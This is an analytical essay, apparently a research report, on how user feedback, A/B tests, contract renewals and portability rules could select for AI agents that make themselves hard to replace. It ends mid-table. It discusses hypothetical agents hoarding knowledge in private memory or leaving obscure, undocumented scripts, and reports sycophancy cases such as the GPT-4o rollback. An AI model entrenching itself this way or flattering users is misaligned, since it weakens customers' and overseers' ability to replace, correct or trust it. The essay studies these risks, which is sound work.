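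The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Users rated conversations well below average when there were signs, often including expressions of regret, that they had acted against their values or made a judgment that wasn't their own. But users who had come to believe something false still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed. User feedback can thus discourage a harm that people recognize before they rate the conversation. But a firm usually discovers the cost of replacing an agent when it tries to do so, long after its staff have rated the work.

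The ratings are weaker evidence about reliance than they first appear. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a reply that encouraged more independence. People who give ratings may also differ from those who don't. The comparison doesn't cover reliance itself, which Sharma and colleagues treat as a separate factor that may make disempowerment more likely.

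Their definition also leaves out much of what makes an agent hard to replace at work. They don't count losing a skill as disempowering if the person can still see the world accurately and act on their values, as when someone who has GPS can no longer navigate by the stars. A finance clerk who forgets how to match invoices by hand wouldn't count as disempowered for that reason alone, but the firm would lose more if it had to do without the agent.

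Companies often train a preference model on people's choices between replies and use its scores as the reward. Most don't train directly on raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model would encourage disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, sampled 32 replies to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to pick the best from increasingly large groups. If the model tended to score disempowering replies higher, their share among the picks would have risen as the groups grew. The share hardly changed in either direction.

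The preference model therefore didn't share the apparent bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for it either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect. Still, the result suggests that the choice of signal matters. Training directly on thumbs up might strengthen users' habit of deferring to the model, while training with this preference model would have left that habit roughly unchanged.

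### Friendliness is a poor measure of retention

Some benchmarks try to measure whether a model is built to keep people using it. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models with 660 prompts covering six kinds of manipulative behavior. One of these, "user retention", is trying to create a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what the model is. The models did this in 77% of cases on average, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B.

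Despite its name, the test doesn't show whether friendly replies brought users back, because no users took part. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the behavior and say high rates are to be expected under those conditions. They also couldn't include the hidden instructions that companies add to their products, which affect how a chatbot behaves.

Each model also gave only one reply per prompt. *CoMPASS* (2026) criticizes another benchmark, INTIMA, for using single replies, because they can't show how a model responds as a user becomes more attached over a conversation. It cites work in which, for 9 of 14 humanlike behaviors, at least half of the instances first appeared after the opening turn. *CoMPASS* runs conversations of up to 12 turns in which the user keeps pressing the model, and it tests separately for treating the model as a person, for attachment and for dependency.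 Separate tests would also help with *DarkBench*'s category, since a user can enjoy a friendly tone without finding the chatbot hard to give up.

Neither benchmark would detect a workplace agent that made itself hard to replace. An agent could answer every message in a businesslike tone and still keep the only explanation of an invoice rule in its private memory.

### Companions and workplace agents

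Most of the evidence that feedback rewards attachment comes from conversations in which people seek company or personal advice. On Meta AI, training on hearts raised them most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Software development made up around 40% of all use.

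A companion's value is also hard to separate from what the user would lose by replacing it. Someone who has spent months talking to one character may lose something they care about if it changes, even if a rival is better in every other way. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' data had written "memory files" to preserve an AI partner's identity across conversations. They saw that they could lose that partner and were trying to protect themselves, as a firm does when it asks for handover notes.

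At work, the person who gives an agent feedback is often not the one who would have to deal with replacing it. A programmer may accept an edit because it solves today's problem, while a colleague has to understand it next year and a manager decides whether to renew the contract. Cursor's signals come mainly from the programmer, who has little reason to complain about an edit that works but is obscure. An agent could therefore earn good feedback for work that is hard to hand over, even if nobody has become attached to the agent.

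### How far credit reaches now

These companies use signals that take anywhere from moments to two weeks to appear, but the slower ones affect the weights less directly:

| Signal | Typical or longest delay | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Heart on a Meta AI reply | Soon after the reply | The weights, through a reward model |
| User continues a character chat | 10 minutes | Which replies became training examples |
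| User responds to Composer's work | Within an hour | The weights |
| User engages with a character during a live test | 7 days | Which versions and training methods Meta kept |
| New user of Meta AI is still active | 14 days | Which reaction Meta chose to train on |

The longest delay between an agent's work and a reward that directly changes its weights is therefore about an hour. Cursor has also improved how it assigns credit within a single long task. In March 2026, it described training Composer to summarize its own progress so that it can learn from runs too long to fit in its context. A later post on Composer 2.5 noted that one error among hundreds of tool calls barely affects the final reward. To address this, Cursor inserts a written hint at the point of the mistake and trains the model on that turn alone. Cursor has used this method to improve coding style and communication, and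 could presumably use it to correct a missing explanation. But both methods assign credit within the agent's own run and don't connect it to what the customer does months later.

An hour is too short for most self-entrenchment to increase an agent's reward. If the invoice agent doesn't record why one supplier has to wait until the third of the month, nobody is likely to need the reason that afternoon. The agent may get slightly better feedback because it finished sooner, but not because it has become harder to replace.

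Training on current users may not penalize the loss of a customer, because a team that moves to another agent stops giving feedback. Unless the developer counts the missing feedback as a bad outcome, the departure doesn't lower the reward, just as Composer's failed tasks didn't while Cursor was discarding them. Average feedback could even improve if the least satisfied teams left first, as the news site's accuracy would if its least predictable readers stopped visiting. To make the reward depend on keeping a customer, a company would have to record departures and trace them to earlier work.

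Cursor's plans could make that easier. Besides lengthening its feedback loop, the company is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, each trained on that organization's interactions. If one of these organizations left, Cursor would know which model it had stopped using and could look through that model's work for the cause. Such a version would also be better adapted to the organization's habits than a new model would be, so it would probably be more useful and harder to replace, even if it documented everything.

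## Release tests and contract renewals as selection

Developers and customers can select among models without gradient updates. A developer may ship a version because its metrics rose, and a customer's decision to renew or leave can affect which version a vendor keeps, even though a customer who leaves stops producing feedback for training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) compares gradient descent to the biological development of a single organism, and the choices of developers, consumers and regulators to the evolutionary forces that determine which organisms survive. Those choices could spread hard-to-replace agents even if training never rewarded that trait.

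### How an A/B test selects

Meta compared a candidate model with the current one in live A/B tests. Language model developers particularly need such tests because a change meant to fix one behavior often shifts others.

Some critics argue that A/B tests will favor models that retain users, whether or not the models help them. Return visits are far easier for a company to measure than whether people got what they needed, and they affect its revenue more directly. Making a model more useful raises return visits, but it is hard. A model may also keep people by agreeing with them, ending each answer with another question to explore, or hiding gaps in its knowledge so that they don't try a rival. A coding agent might build its vendor's models into every application that needs a model.

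The critics compare an A/B test to REINFORCE with a reward of 0 or 1. In REINFORCE, a reward of 1 makes the sampled actions more likely, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. Similarly, developers use an A/B test to accept or discard a proposed update. The comparison is loose, because REINFORCE computes its update from the behavior that earned the reward, while an A/B test only filters updates that developers made for other reasons. The test can't favor agents that entrench themselves if none of the candidates does so.

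Critics concede that release tests exert only weak selection pressure. Each proposed update yields about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The critics doubt that these tests have shaped models much so far.

Short tests can also mislead. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) argues that A/B experiments on recommenders may lead to false conclusions because of how users join and leave. A week-long test would miss most of the cost of replacing a work agent, because that cost builds up over months.

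An A/B test of work agents may also favor the current version for a reason unrelated to retention metrics. Customers in the test group already have files that the current version wrote, and the candidate has to work from them. If the invoice agent wrote its scripts in a shorthand that only it reads well, the candidate will do worse than it would on fresh work, and the developer may reject it. No experiment has shown this, and Khraishi and colleagues found no average advantage for the incumbent in short dialogues. A developer could check for the effect by also testing both versions on work that neither has touched.

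### The April 2025 update of GPT-4o

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered people. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), developers usually test many small changes to training separately and then combine them into one candidate. The candidate goes through automated tests and safety tests, and internal experts try it themselves. A small A/B test then compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

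The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included more recent data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the decision from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the few that scored best on intelligence and safety. One version, which they called HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the share of people returning each day or week had become an important measure of success at OpenAI.

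The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users excessively. But OpenAI didn't test for sycophancy before release, and the results of its other tests generally looked good. OpenAI says it launched the model because users who had tried it responded positively, and calls this the wrong decision.

Complaints began at once. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

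Training on thumbs-up data probably pushed the model toward flattery, and the model then passed selection because the A/B test relied on similar user reactions. The case doesn't show that A/B testing alone would have produced a flattering model. It also doesn't show how much of the rise in return visits came from flattery, since HH differed from the previous version in several ways.

Combining changes also made the mistake harder to undo. OpenAI went back to the March version, although its CEO, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't want to go back further and lose that version's gains in math, science and coding. A vendor could likewise keep a habit that makes an agent hard to replace if removing it meant losing improvements that came with it.

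The correction took only days because users could see the flattery in a single reply. If an agent had left explanations out of a customer's files, nobody would have complained that weekend.

### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to treating problems with personality, reliability and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good and the evidence of a problem is only qualitative. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. Under these rules, a reviewer could in principle stop a launch over unreadable files, but only if reviewers looked at the files.

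OpenAI also changed how it uses feedback. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. In August 2025, its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* said the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for. It added that the company looks at whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

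Judging agents over a longer period should help against flattery, which people may enjoy at first but resent a month later. But it could encourage self-entrenchment, because a customer has more undocumented scripts after a year than after a week.

OpenAI continued to target return visits. In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a linked memo set a goal of raising daily users 5% by the end of the year.

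### Who renews, how often and on what evidence

At the invoice firm, clerks work with the agent every day, but a finance manager probably decides whether to keep paying for it. How often the manager makes that decision depends on the contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by usage, according to the prospectus for its stock offering. Much of the company's revenue comes under contracts that let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

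These customers can in effect decide every week. Anthropic is also offering discounts to those who accept multi-year contracts with minimum payments and no right to cancel, and they would decide much less often. Such contracts are still a small part of the business. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile for investors, puts revenue contracted but not yet earned at $13.8 billion at the end of September, less than the $17.0 billion the company earned in the third quarter alone.

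Customers see what they pay, whether the work gets done and what rivals offer. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the head of one company describes the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models as "existential". According to Sacra, companies often use both Anthropic and OpenAI and move work between them as new releases change which model does a task best. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) links Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth to how good its models were in practice compared with rivals'. None of these accounts mentions the state of the files an agent leaves behind.

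The totals that vendors report are even less informative. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which compares what the same customers spend now with what they spent a year earlier, was about 900%. It could be 900% if every customer had stayed and spent nine times as much, or if customers who accounted for a tenth of the earlier spending had left and the rest spent ten times as much.

### How a renewal could return to training

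A vendor that loses customers may study why they left and add related tasks to training. If the invoice agent lost a contract because it mishandled credit notes, the vendor would train the next model on credit notes. This would mostly reward better work, unless the agent's score on the new tasks also depended on avoiding replacement.

Renewals could affect the reward more directly if a developer trained a reward model to predict them from an agent's files and messages, much as Meta trained one to predict users' heart reactions. If customers locked in by an agent's undocumented scripts renewed more often, the reward model could learn to score such scripts highly.

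Even without any such reward, customers who stay supply more data. If one group of 100 customers renews at 90% a year and another at 80%, 73 of the first group and 51 of the second remain after three years, so the first supplies about 1.4 times as much recent work. If the first group stays because its agent makes itself hard to replace, that habit becomes more common in the data the next model learns to imitate.

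If a vendor fine-tuned a model for one client, that client's renewal decisions would affect the model's policy more directly. The vendor would keep training the client's version for as long as the client renewed, and might copy it as the starting point for new clients. If the vendor always copied the version whose client had stayed longest, a habit that made the agent hard to replace could spread to firms that had never had a reason to accept it.

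Outcome-based pricing would supply much more frequent data. The invoice firm, for example, might pay a fixed sum for each correctly matched invoice. Sacra notes that Anthropic's service for running agents instead charges $0.08 per active hour plus the price of the text processed. When customers pay for usage, scripts that need constant attention bring the vendor more revenue as long as the customer stays. Outcome-based pricing removes that gain because the vendor bears the cost of extra work.

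It also gives the vendor a record of success or failure for every invoice, which the vendor could use as a reward. But like a test of the final output, that record doesn't show how hard the scripts are to maintain. The vendor also stops earning when the firm moves to a rival, so it still has a reason to keep the firm from leaving. A contract could counter this by withholding part of the payment until another agent has completed a sample of the work using the files.

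### How much a renewal can teach

A rough calculation shows how little information renewals contain. Assume that each customer has a 90% chance of renewing. The average information in one decision is

H = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

This is less than one bit because the answer is usually yes. The table compares it with other signals, treating every outcome as independent:

| Signal | Assumption | Most information it can carry |
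|---|---|---|
| One release test | Pass and fail equally likely | 1 bit |
| One yearly renewal | 90% renew | 0.47 bits |
| Yearly renewals from 1,000 customers | 90% renew | 469 bits |
| One firm's invoices for a month, priced by outcome | 10,000 invoices, 95% correct | About 2,900 bits |
| One training run | 500,000 episodes, half of them successful | 500,000 bits |

The training run can carry about a thousand times as much information as a year of renewals from 1,000 customers. Most of the information in every row is about something other than entrenchment. The invoice results, for instance, measure how well the agent matches invoices but don't measure how hard it would be to replace.

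A vendor may also discard much of the information in the renewals. If it puts half its customers on one version and half on another, then keeps the version with more renewals, it reduces the 469 bits to a choice between two versions, which carries at most one bit.

That choice could easily be due to luck. Suppose 10% of customers would leave a version that kept tidy files, and an entrenching version would retain a tenth of those. Renewals would rise from 90% to 91%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the vendor would need about 13,500 customers on each version. By comparison, Sacra counts 11,900 Anthropic customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. If the entrenching version retained half of those who would have left, renewals would rise to 95%, and the vendor would need only about 430 customers on each version.

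### What a renewal selects

When the invoice firm renews, it keeps a whole product, including the harness, the memory store, the price and the support. The vendor may change the model inside without the firm deciding anything. Cursor, for example, built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. A team that renews with Cursor keeps the product even if Cursor later builds it on another company's model.

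Renewals can favor an agent's tendency to make itself hard to replace only if competing models differ in that tendency and the difference affects who renews. If every available model leaves equally poor notes, customers may be stuck with the one they have, but their renewals don't favor poor notes. If the models differ but customers choose on price, renewals favor lower prices.

A lasting effect also requires later versions to inherit the disposition. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers inheritance easy, since developers need only copy earlier AI systems, train new ones on them or otherwise let them influence the new ones. That is plausible for behavior in general, but it's less clear that a specific habit, such as omitting the reasons for a fix, would survive a new base model, new data and new instructions.

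If a vendor didn't choose between versions, renewals would only slowly change the share of customers on each. For example, equal numbers of customers might start on a tidy version, which 90% renew each year, and an entrenching version, which 95% renew. If no new customers joined, the entrenching version's share would rise from 50% to 51.4% after one year and 63% after ten. Vendors replace their models long before ten years pass. A vendor that compared the two versions and dropped the tidy one would move every customer to the entrenching one at once.

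Renewals also reward the lock-in that vendors design into a product. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic needs to create switching costs by becoming embedded in how its customers work. Selection among vendors could therefore increase lock-in even if their models' behavior stayed the same.

The best strategy for one copy of an agent may be bad for the version as a whole. *Alignment by Socialization* illustrates this with a population in which every copy faces the same uncertain conditions. In 80% of generations, only copies that pursue the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only those that follow a rule of conduct do. A copy that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, but if all copies do so, the population dies out the first time only rule-followers can reproduce. The population grows fastest in the long run if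 80% of its copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, although a copy then succeeds only 68% of the time on average.

An agent that left obscure files everywhere could face the same kind of shared risk. It might keep more contracts in most years, then lose many at once when auditors started testing handovers. The example is far harsher than any real market, because firms would check their files at different times and a vendor could retrain its model after a bad year.

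### GPT-4o's return and retirement

In early August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, with no transition period. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the old model for paying subscribers. Altman wrote that the company would "watch usage to determine how long to support it" (quoted in Willison, 2025). *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) connects the reversal to canceled subscriptions. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways (Thurrott, *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism*).

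*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some of these users had spent a long time learning its quirks and building prompts and procedures around its answers. The posts came from only 381 accounts on one platform, so they can't show how common either reason was among ChatGPT's users.

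Much of the anger was about how OpenAI handled the change. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme and found that slightly more dealt with the company's response and whether people trusted the company than with their experiences of the model. Some of the resistance might therefore have faded if OpenAI had given people notice and a choice.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, about six months after restoring it. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The number may have been several times higher, because Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025.

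The protest also influenced later models. OpenAI said it had restored GPT-4o because some subscribers needed more time to switch models for uses such as creative brainstorming, and because they liked its warmth. It said their feedback had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and how those models support creative work. Users' resistance thus kept GPT-4o in service and helped OpenAI decide which of its traits to reproduce in later models, which did not require copying its weights.

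Some researchers see this attachment as a safety problem. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a warning that a model optimized for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) argues that attachment shortens the time in which companies and regulators can effectively control a model's behavior, because users may experience even a safety change as the loss of a companion.

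None of this shows that GPT-4o learned to make itself hard to replace. People may simply have valued its warmth, which made it a better model for them. Adapting their prompts to it did make it harder to switch, but they did that work themselves and might have done the same with any model they used for long enough.

The GPT-4o case shows that the difficulty of moving to a new model can make a vendor reverse a decision within days. It doesn't show that a work agent's obscure files would have the same effect, since GPT-4o's users could see what they were losing and complain in public.

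Business customers' dependence on an old model delayed its removal but did not prevent it. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, these customers could use GPT-4o in their customized assistants until April 3, seven weeks after its general retirement. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes temporary access to selected older models for organizations whose workflows rely on them.

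A vendor gains when customers find it hard to leave for a rival, but loses when they can't move to its own next model. One reason OpenAI gave for retiring GPT-4o was that it could then focus on the models most people use. A vendor therefore has an incentive to make agents whose work its own later models can easily take over, but less incentive to make that work easy for a competitor's model or a person to continue.

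## Customers who demand portability

Portability is the ability to move data, memory, tools and working procedures to another provider at low cost. Vendors have little reason to offer it unless customers insist on it or a law requires it. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how buyers respond to products that are costly to leave, and governments now write portability into law and purchasing rules. Demand for portability could penalize agents that make themselves hard to replace. But most portability rules deal with a vendor's formats, fees and notice periods, and a vendor could comply with all of them without changing how its agent works.

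### A bargain first and a higher price later

Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, survey this research and start from a model with two identical sellers, one buyer and two periods. Serving the buyer costs a seller c₁ in the first period and c₂ in the second. Sellers can't commit to a second-period price in advance, and changing sellers costs the buyer s. In the second period, the rival would offer a price of c₂, so the incumbent can charge just under c₂ + s and keep the buyer. Both sellers foresee this profit and compete for it, which drives the first price down to c₁ − s. In total the buyer pays

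(c₁ − s) + (c₂ + s) = c₁ + c₂

which is what it would pay if switching were free. It doesn't matter here whether the buyer looks ahead, because competition between sellers who do look ahead has already turned the later profit into an early discount.

Foresight does matter if the buyer may have to leave. Suppose it costs any vendor 50 a year to run the invoice agent, and there is a 10% chance that the firm's vendor can't serve it in year 2. The firm would then pay a rival 50 plus the replacement cost. The incumbent expects to collect its extra profit only 90% of the time, so it offers a smaller discount at the start. If vendors just break even, the firm pays:

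| | Tidy agent (replacement cost 5) | Entrenching agent (replacement cost 15) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| Year 2, whether it stays or leaves | 55 | 65 |
| Total | 100.5 | 101.5 |

The entrenching agent costs 9 less than the tidy agent in the first year and 10 more in the second. A firm that looks ahead therefore chooses the tidy agent, which costs 1 less over the two years, but a firm that compares only first-year prices chooses the entrenching agent.

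Looking ahead has a drawback for buyers as a group. Klemperer (1987), in *The Competitiveness of Markets with Switching Costs*, points out that buyers expect a seller with many customers to charge more later, so an early price cut attracts fewer of them and sellers have less reason to offer one. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that switching costs probably raise prices on balance. They add that a seller can also exploit locked-in buyers by lowering quality. An AI vendor could do this by quietly moving a customer's work to a cheaper model.

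A federal contract has followed part of this pattern. In September 2026, OpenAI's deal with US agencies changed from a flat fee to a usage-based discount, according to *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI* (Robles, 2026). But the new terms are still a discount, and a vendor may charge by usage simply because heavy users cost more to serve.

### Whether buyers of agents can look ahead

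The model's assumption about future prices fits AI agents fairly well, because a customer who pays by usage and can leave at short notice usually has no promise about next year's price or which AI model it will get.

Farrell and Klemperer assume that buyers know the quality of every product before they buy any, which doesn't fit agents well. A firm choosing an invoice agent can read the price and the export terms, but it can't tell whether the agent will write down why one supplier has to wait until the third of the month. Much of the cost of replacing the agent depends on work it hasn't yet done when the firm signs.

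Another of Farrell and Klemperer's examples is closer to the firm's position. Shops often advertise only some of their prices, and customers learn the rest once they are inside, when going elsewhere would be a nuisance. Competition then makes the advertised prices low and the others high. The replacement cost that an agent creates is like an unadvertised price, except that the vendor may not know it either.

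The model also assumes that a seller can charge old and new customers differently. A vendor can do this when it negotiates each contract separately. If it sells through a public price list, it has to choose between a high price that exploits its existing customers and a low one that attracts new ones. In many of the models that Farrell and Klemperer review, the seller with more locked-in customers chooses the higher price and gradually loses market share. Under a single price list, customers with tidy files would therefore pay more because other customers are locked in.

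### What a customer can take under EU law

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to switch providers. According to PYMNTS, a customer can end a contract on no more than two months' notice, and the provider must then usually complete the move within 30 days. The rules cover software sold as an online service as well as rented computing infrastructure. From January 12, 2027, most providers may no longer charge for switching, though they may still set a proportionate penalty for ending a fixed-term contract early.

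It is unclear how many AI agents these rules cover. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* calls the definition of a covered service unclear, particularly for resellers and many kinds of online software. The law firm also says it is unclear whether customers can end any contract early or can only demand the transfer of their data.

EU lawmakers are also revising the Act, but the changes are not yet law. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 (Simmons & Simmons, *Regulating Data*, 2026), and the Council of the EU announced on October 21 that member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 (KIberblick, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026).

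The Council text that Greenberg Traurig analyzed would exempt contracts signed on or before September 12, 2025, if they are for services that a provider has largely adapted to a single customer or for services from smaller providers. Neither exemption would cover rented infrastructure, and the limits on switching charges would still apply to exempt contracts. A firm that bought an agent after that date would keep its full rights, if the Act covers the agent at all.

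Transfer fees are probably a small part of the cost of replacing an agent. TechRound reports that most Amazon Web Services customers pay nothing to move data because the first 100 gigabytes each month are free. A year of invoice scripts and notes could easily fit within that limit. Google has dropped transfer fees for customers who run work on its cloud and another provider's at the same time, which should make it cheaper to try a rival before leaving.

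Suppose the invoice firm's replacement cost of 15 consists of 1 for fees, 4 for converting files and reconnecting systems, and 10 for finding out why certain suppliers get special treatment. The Data Act removes the fees and should reduce the cost of converting and reconnecting. It does little to reduce the cost of finding out about the suppliers, because the firm can export only what someone has recorded.

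### What US agencies ask for

In a study cited by Farrell and Klemperer, Greenstein examined US federal purchases of mainframe computers in the 1970s. He found that agencies were likely to buy again from their existing supplier, even after he controlled for other reasons that supplier might have suited them.

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies spend money, told them to prevent this kind of lock-in when buying AI in OMB's *M-24-18* (2024). In April 2025 its director replaced that memo with M-25-22. There Vought (2025), in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tells agencies to put terms against lock-in into their AI contracts. These can include:

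- transfer of the vendor's knowledge
- portable data and models
- rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract
- clear licensing and pricing

The memo applies to contracts whose solicitations were issued after the end of September 2025, and to renewals of older contracts after that date. It doesn't cover national security systems or common commercial products with some AI built in.

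Knowledge transfer comes closest to addressing self-entrenchment, since it could include the reasons behind an agent's work. Vought also suggests that agencies favor bidders who document their decisions well enough for another vendor to take over an AI tool. But that suggestion mainly concerns how the vendor built the tool, so an agent could come with excellent documentation of its own design and still leave none for the scripts it writes while working.

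Timing is another weakness. Vought tells agencies to plan the transfer of data and other assets as soon as they decide not to extend a contract. By then the incumbent has little to gain from helping, and an agent may no longer have a record of why it made a fix eight months earlier. An agency that wants such explanations would have to ask for them during the work.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, has since added a standard clause for contracts to buy language models, including agents. It took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking will follow. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service from the vendor. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that vendors must tell the government within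 seven days if a change makes a model materially less accurate or safe. The government can run its own automated tests and stop using a model at any time.

The clause also makes the vendor liable for the cost of decommissioning its system, up to 25% of the value of the order, if the government ends the contract because the vendor is at fault. This gives a vendor some reason to make its product easy to remove. But that cost may not include the weeks a successor spends working out what the old agent did, and the vendor isn't liable when an agency leaves because it has found something better.

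Private buyers have less power to set such terms. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause, which gives the buyer notice of a model change, access to the new model, and time to test it. An invoice firm could use that time to check whether the new model can work with the old one's scripts.

### Tool connections, instructions and memory

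Open standards can make agents easier to replace, even without a contract. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, gives models a common way to connect to outside tools and data. If the invoice firm has connected its accounting system through MCP, a rival agent that supports the protocol can use the same connection. But the rival would still have to learn when to look up a purchase order and which results to distrust. An agent could also build an MCP tool that meets the standard but is hard for other agents to use because its names and options are cryptic.

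AGENTS.md is a plain text file in a code repository with instructions for coding agents on how to build, test and change the project. Any agent or person can read it. The instructions may still suit one model better than another, for example if a team has added a warning for each mistake its current agent tends to make. A new agent would make different mistakes, which those warnings wouldn't cover.

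Some assistants can also import memory from a rival. Typically, the user asks the old assistant to write down what it remembers and gives the text to the new one. This works well for facts and preferences, but the old assistant decides what to include. The robot notes that omitted closing the gripper show how an agent can leave out something it always does.

| | What moves | What may stay behind |
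|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | The customer's data | Reasons that nobody recorded |
| Contract terms under M-25-22 | Data, and code or models made under the contract | Knowledge that the transfer plan leaves out |
| MCP | Connections to tools and data | Judgment about when and how to use them |
| AGENTS.md | Written instructions for a project | Habits the instructions assume |
| Memory import | Facts and preferences | Whatever the old assistant omits |

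All of these move text, data or connections, so they are more useful when an agent writes things down clearly. Studies of agents' notes found that most of the notes' value carries over to other models, which suggests that the main obstacle to portability is missing information rather than a format only one model can use.

### How readily firms move

Sacra describes companies that use both Anthropic and OpenAI and shift work between them as models improve. Sending a new task to a different model takes little effort, but a firm that does this every week may still be unable to hand over the invoice job that one agent has done for a year. To judge how easily agents can be replaced, it would be more useful to know how many long-running jobs move to a different agent and how much work each handover takes.

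Economists have estimated switching costs without following individual customers. Farrell and Klemperer describe a study by Kim and colleagues that used only aggregate market data on Norwegian bank loans. The study estimated that changing banks cost about 4% of the loan, and suggested that the cost was higher for smaller customers. Researchers could try the same approach on AI vendors, which rarely publish customer histories. However, it would give one figure for all the costs of leaving and wouldn't show how much came from the agent's conduct.

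Anthropic's customers had to move off its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at once on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and complying with it meant disabling both models for every customer. The Commerce Department had lifted the controls by July 1, according to Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

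This forced replacement was a poor test of self-entrenchment. The models had launched only three days earlier (Stan, 2026, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*), so most customers had little work that only those models had done. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so customers could switch without changing vendor. If a customer had a job running that evening, the loss probably depended on whether the files and the log were intact, as in KC and Budathoki's tests of interrupted work. Withdrawing a model after a year of use would be a much better test of accumulated dependence.

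The episode does show that customers may have to leave even a leading vendor. A right to advance notice would have been little help, because Anthropic had no notice to pass on. In July, Zava advised buyers to ask for notice, secure export rights and keep a fallback ready. Exported files and a fallback would have been more useful that evening than a right to notice.

### From a contract to a model's habits

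Suppose a vendor has two versions of its invoice agent, one that keeps its work tidy and one that makes itself hard to replace. The vendor adds an export button, supports MCP and drops its transfer fees. Both versions now meet the usual demands for portability equally well, because the button exports an illegible script just as it exports a clear one. The objection that portability terms bind the vendor but don't change the agent's habits is correct for terms like these.

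Such terms could even strengthen selection for self-entrenchment. Suppose a rival is worth 10 more to the firm this year, and the firm looks only one year ahead. The replacement cost comes partly from the product and partly from how the agent has worked:

| | From the product | From the agent's conduct | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed product, tidy agent | 20 | 3 | Stays |
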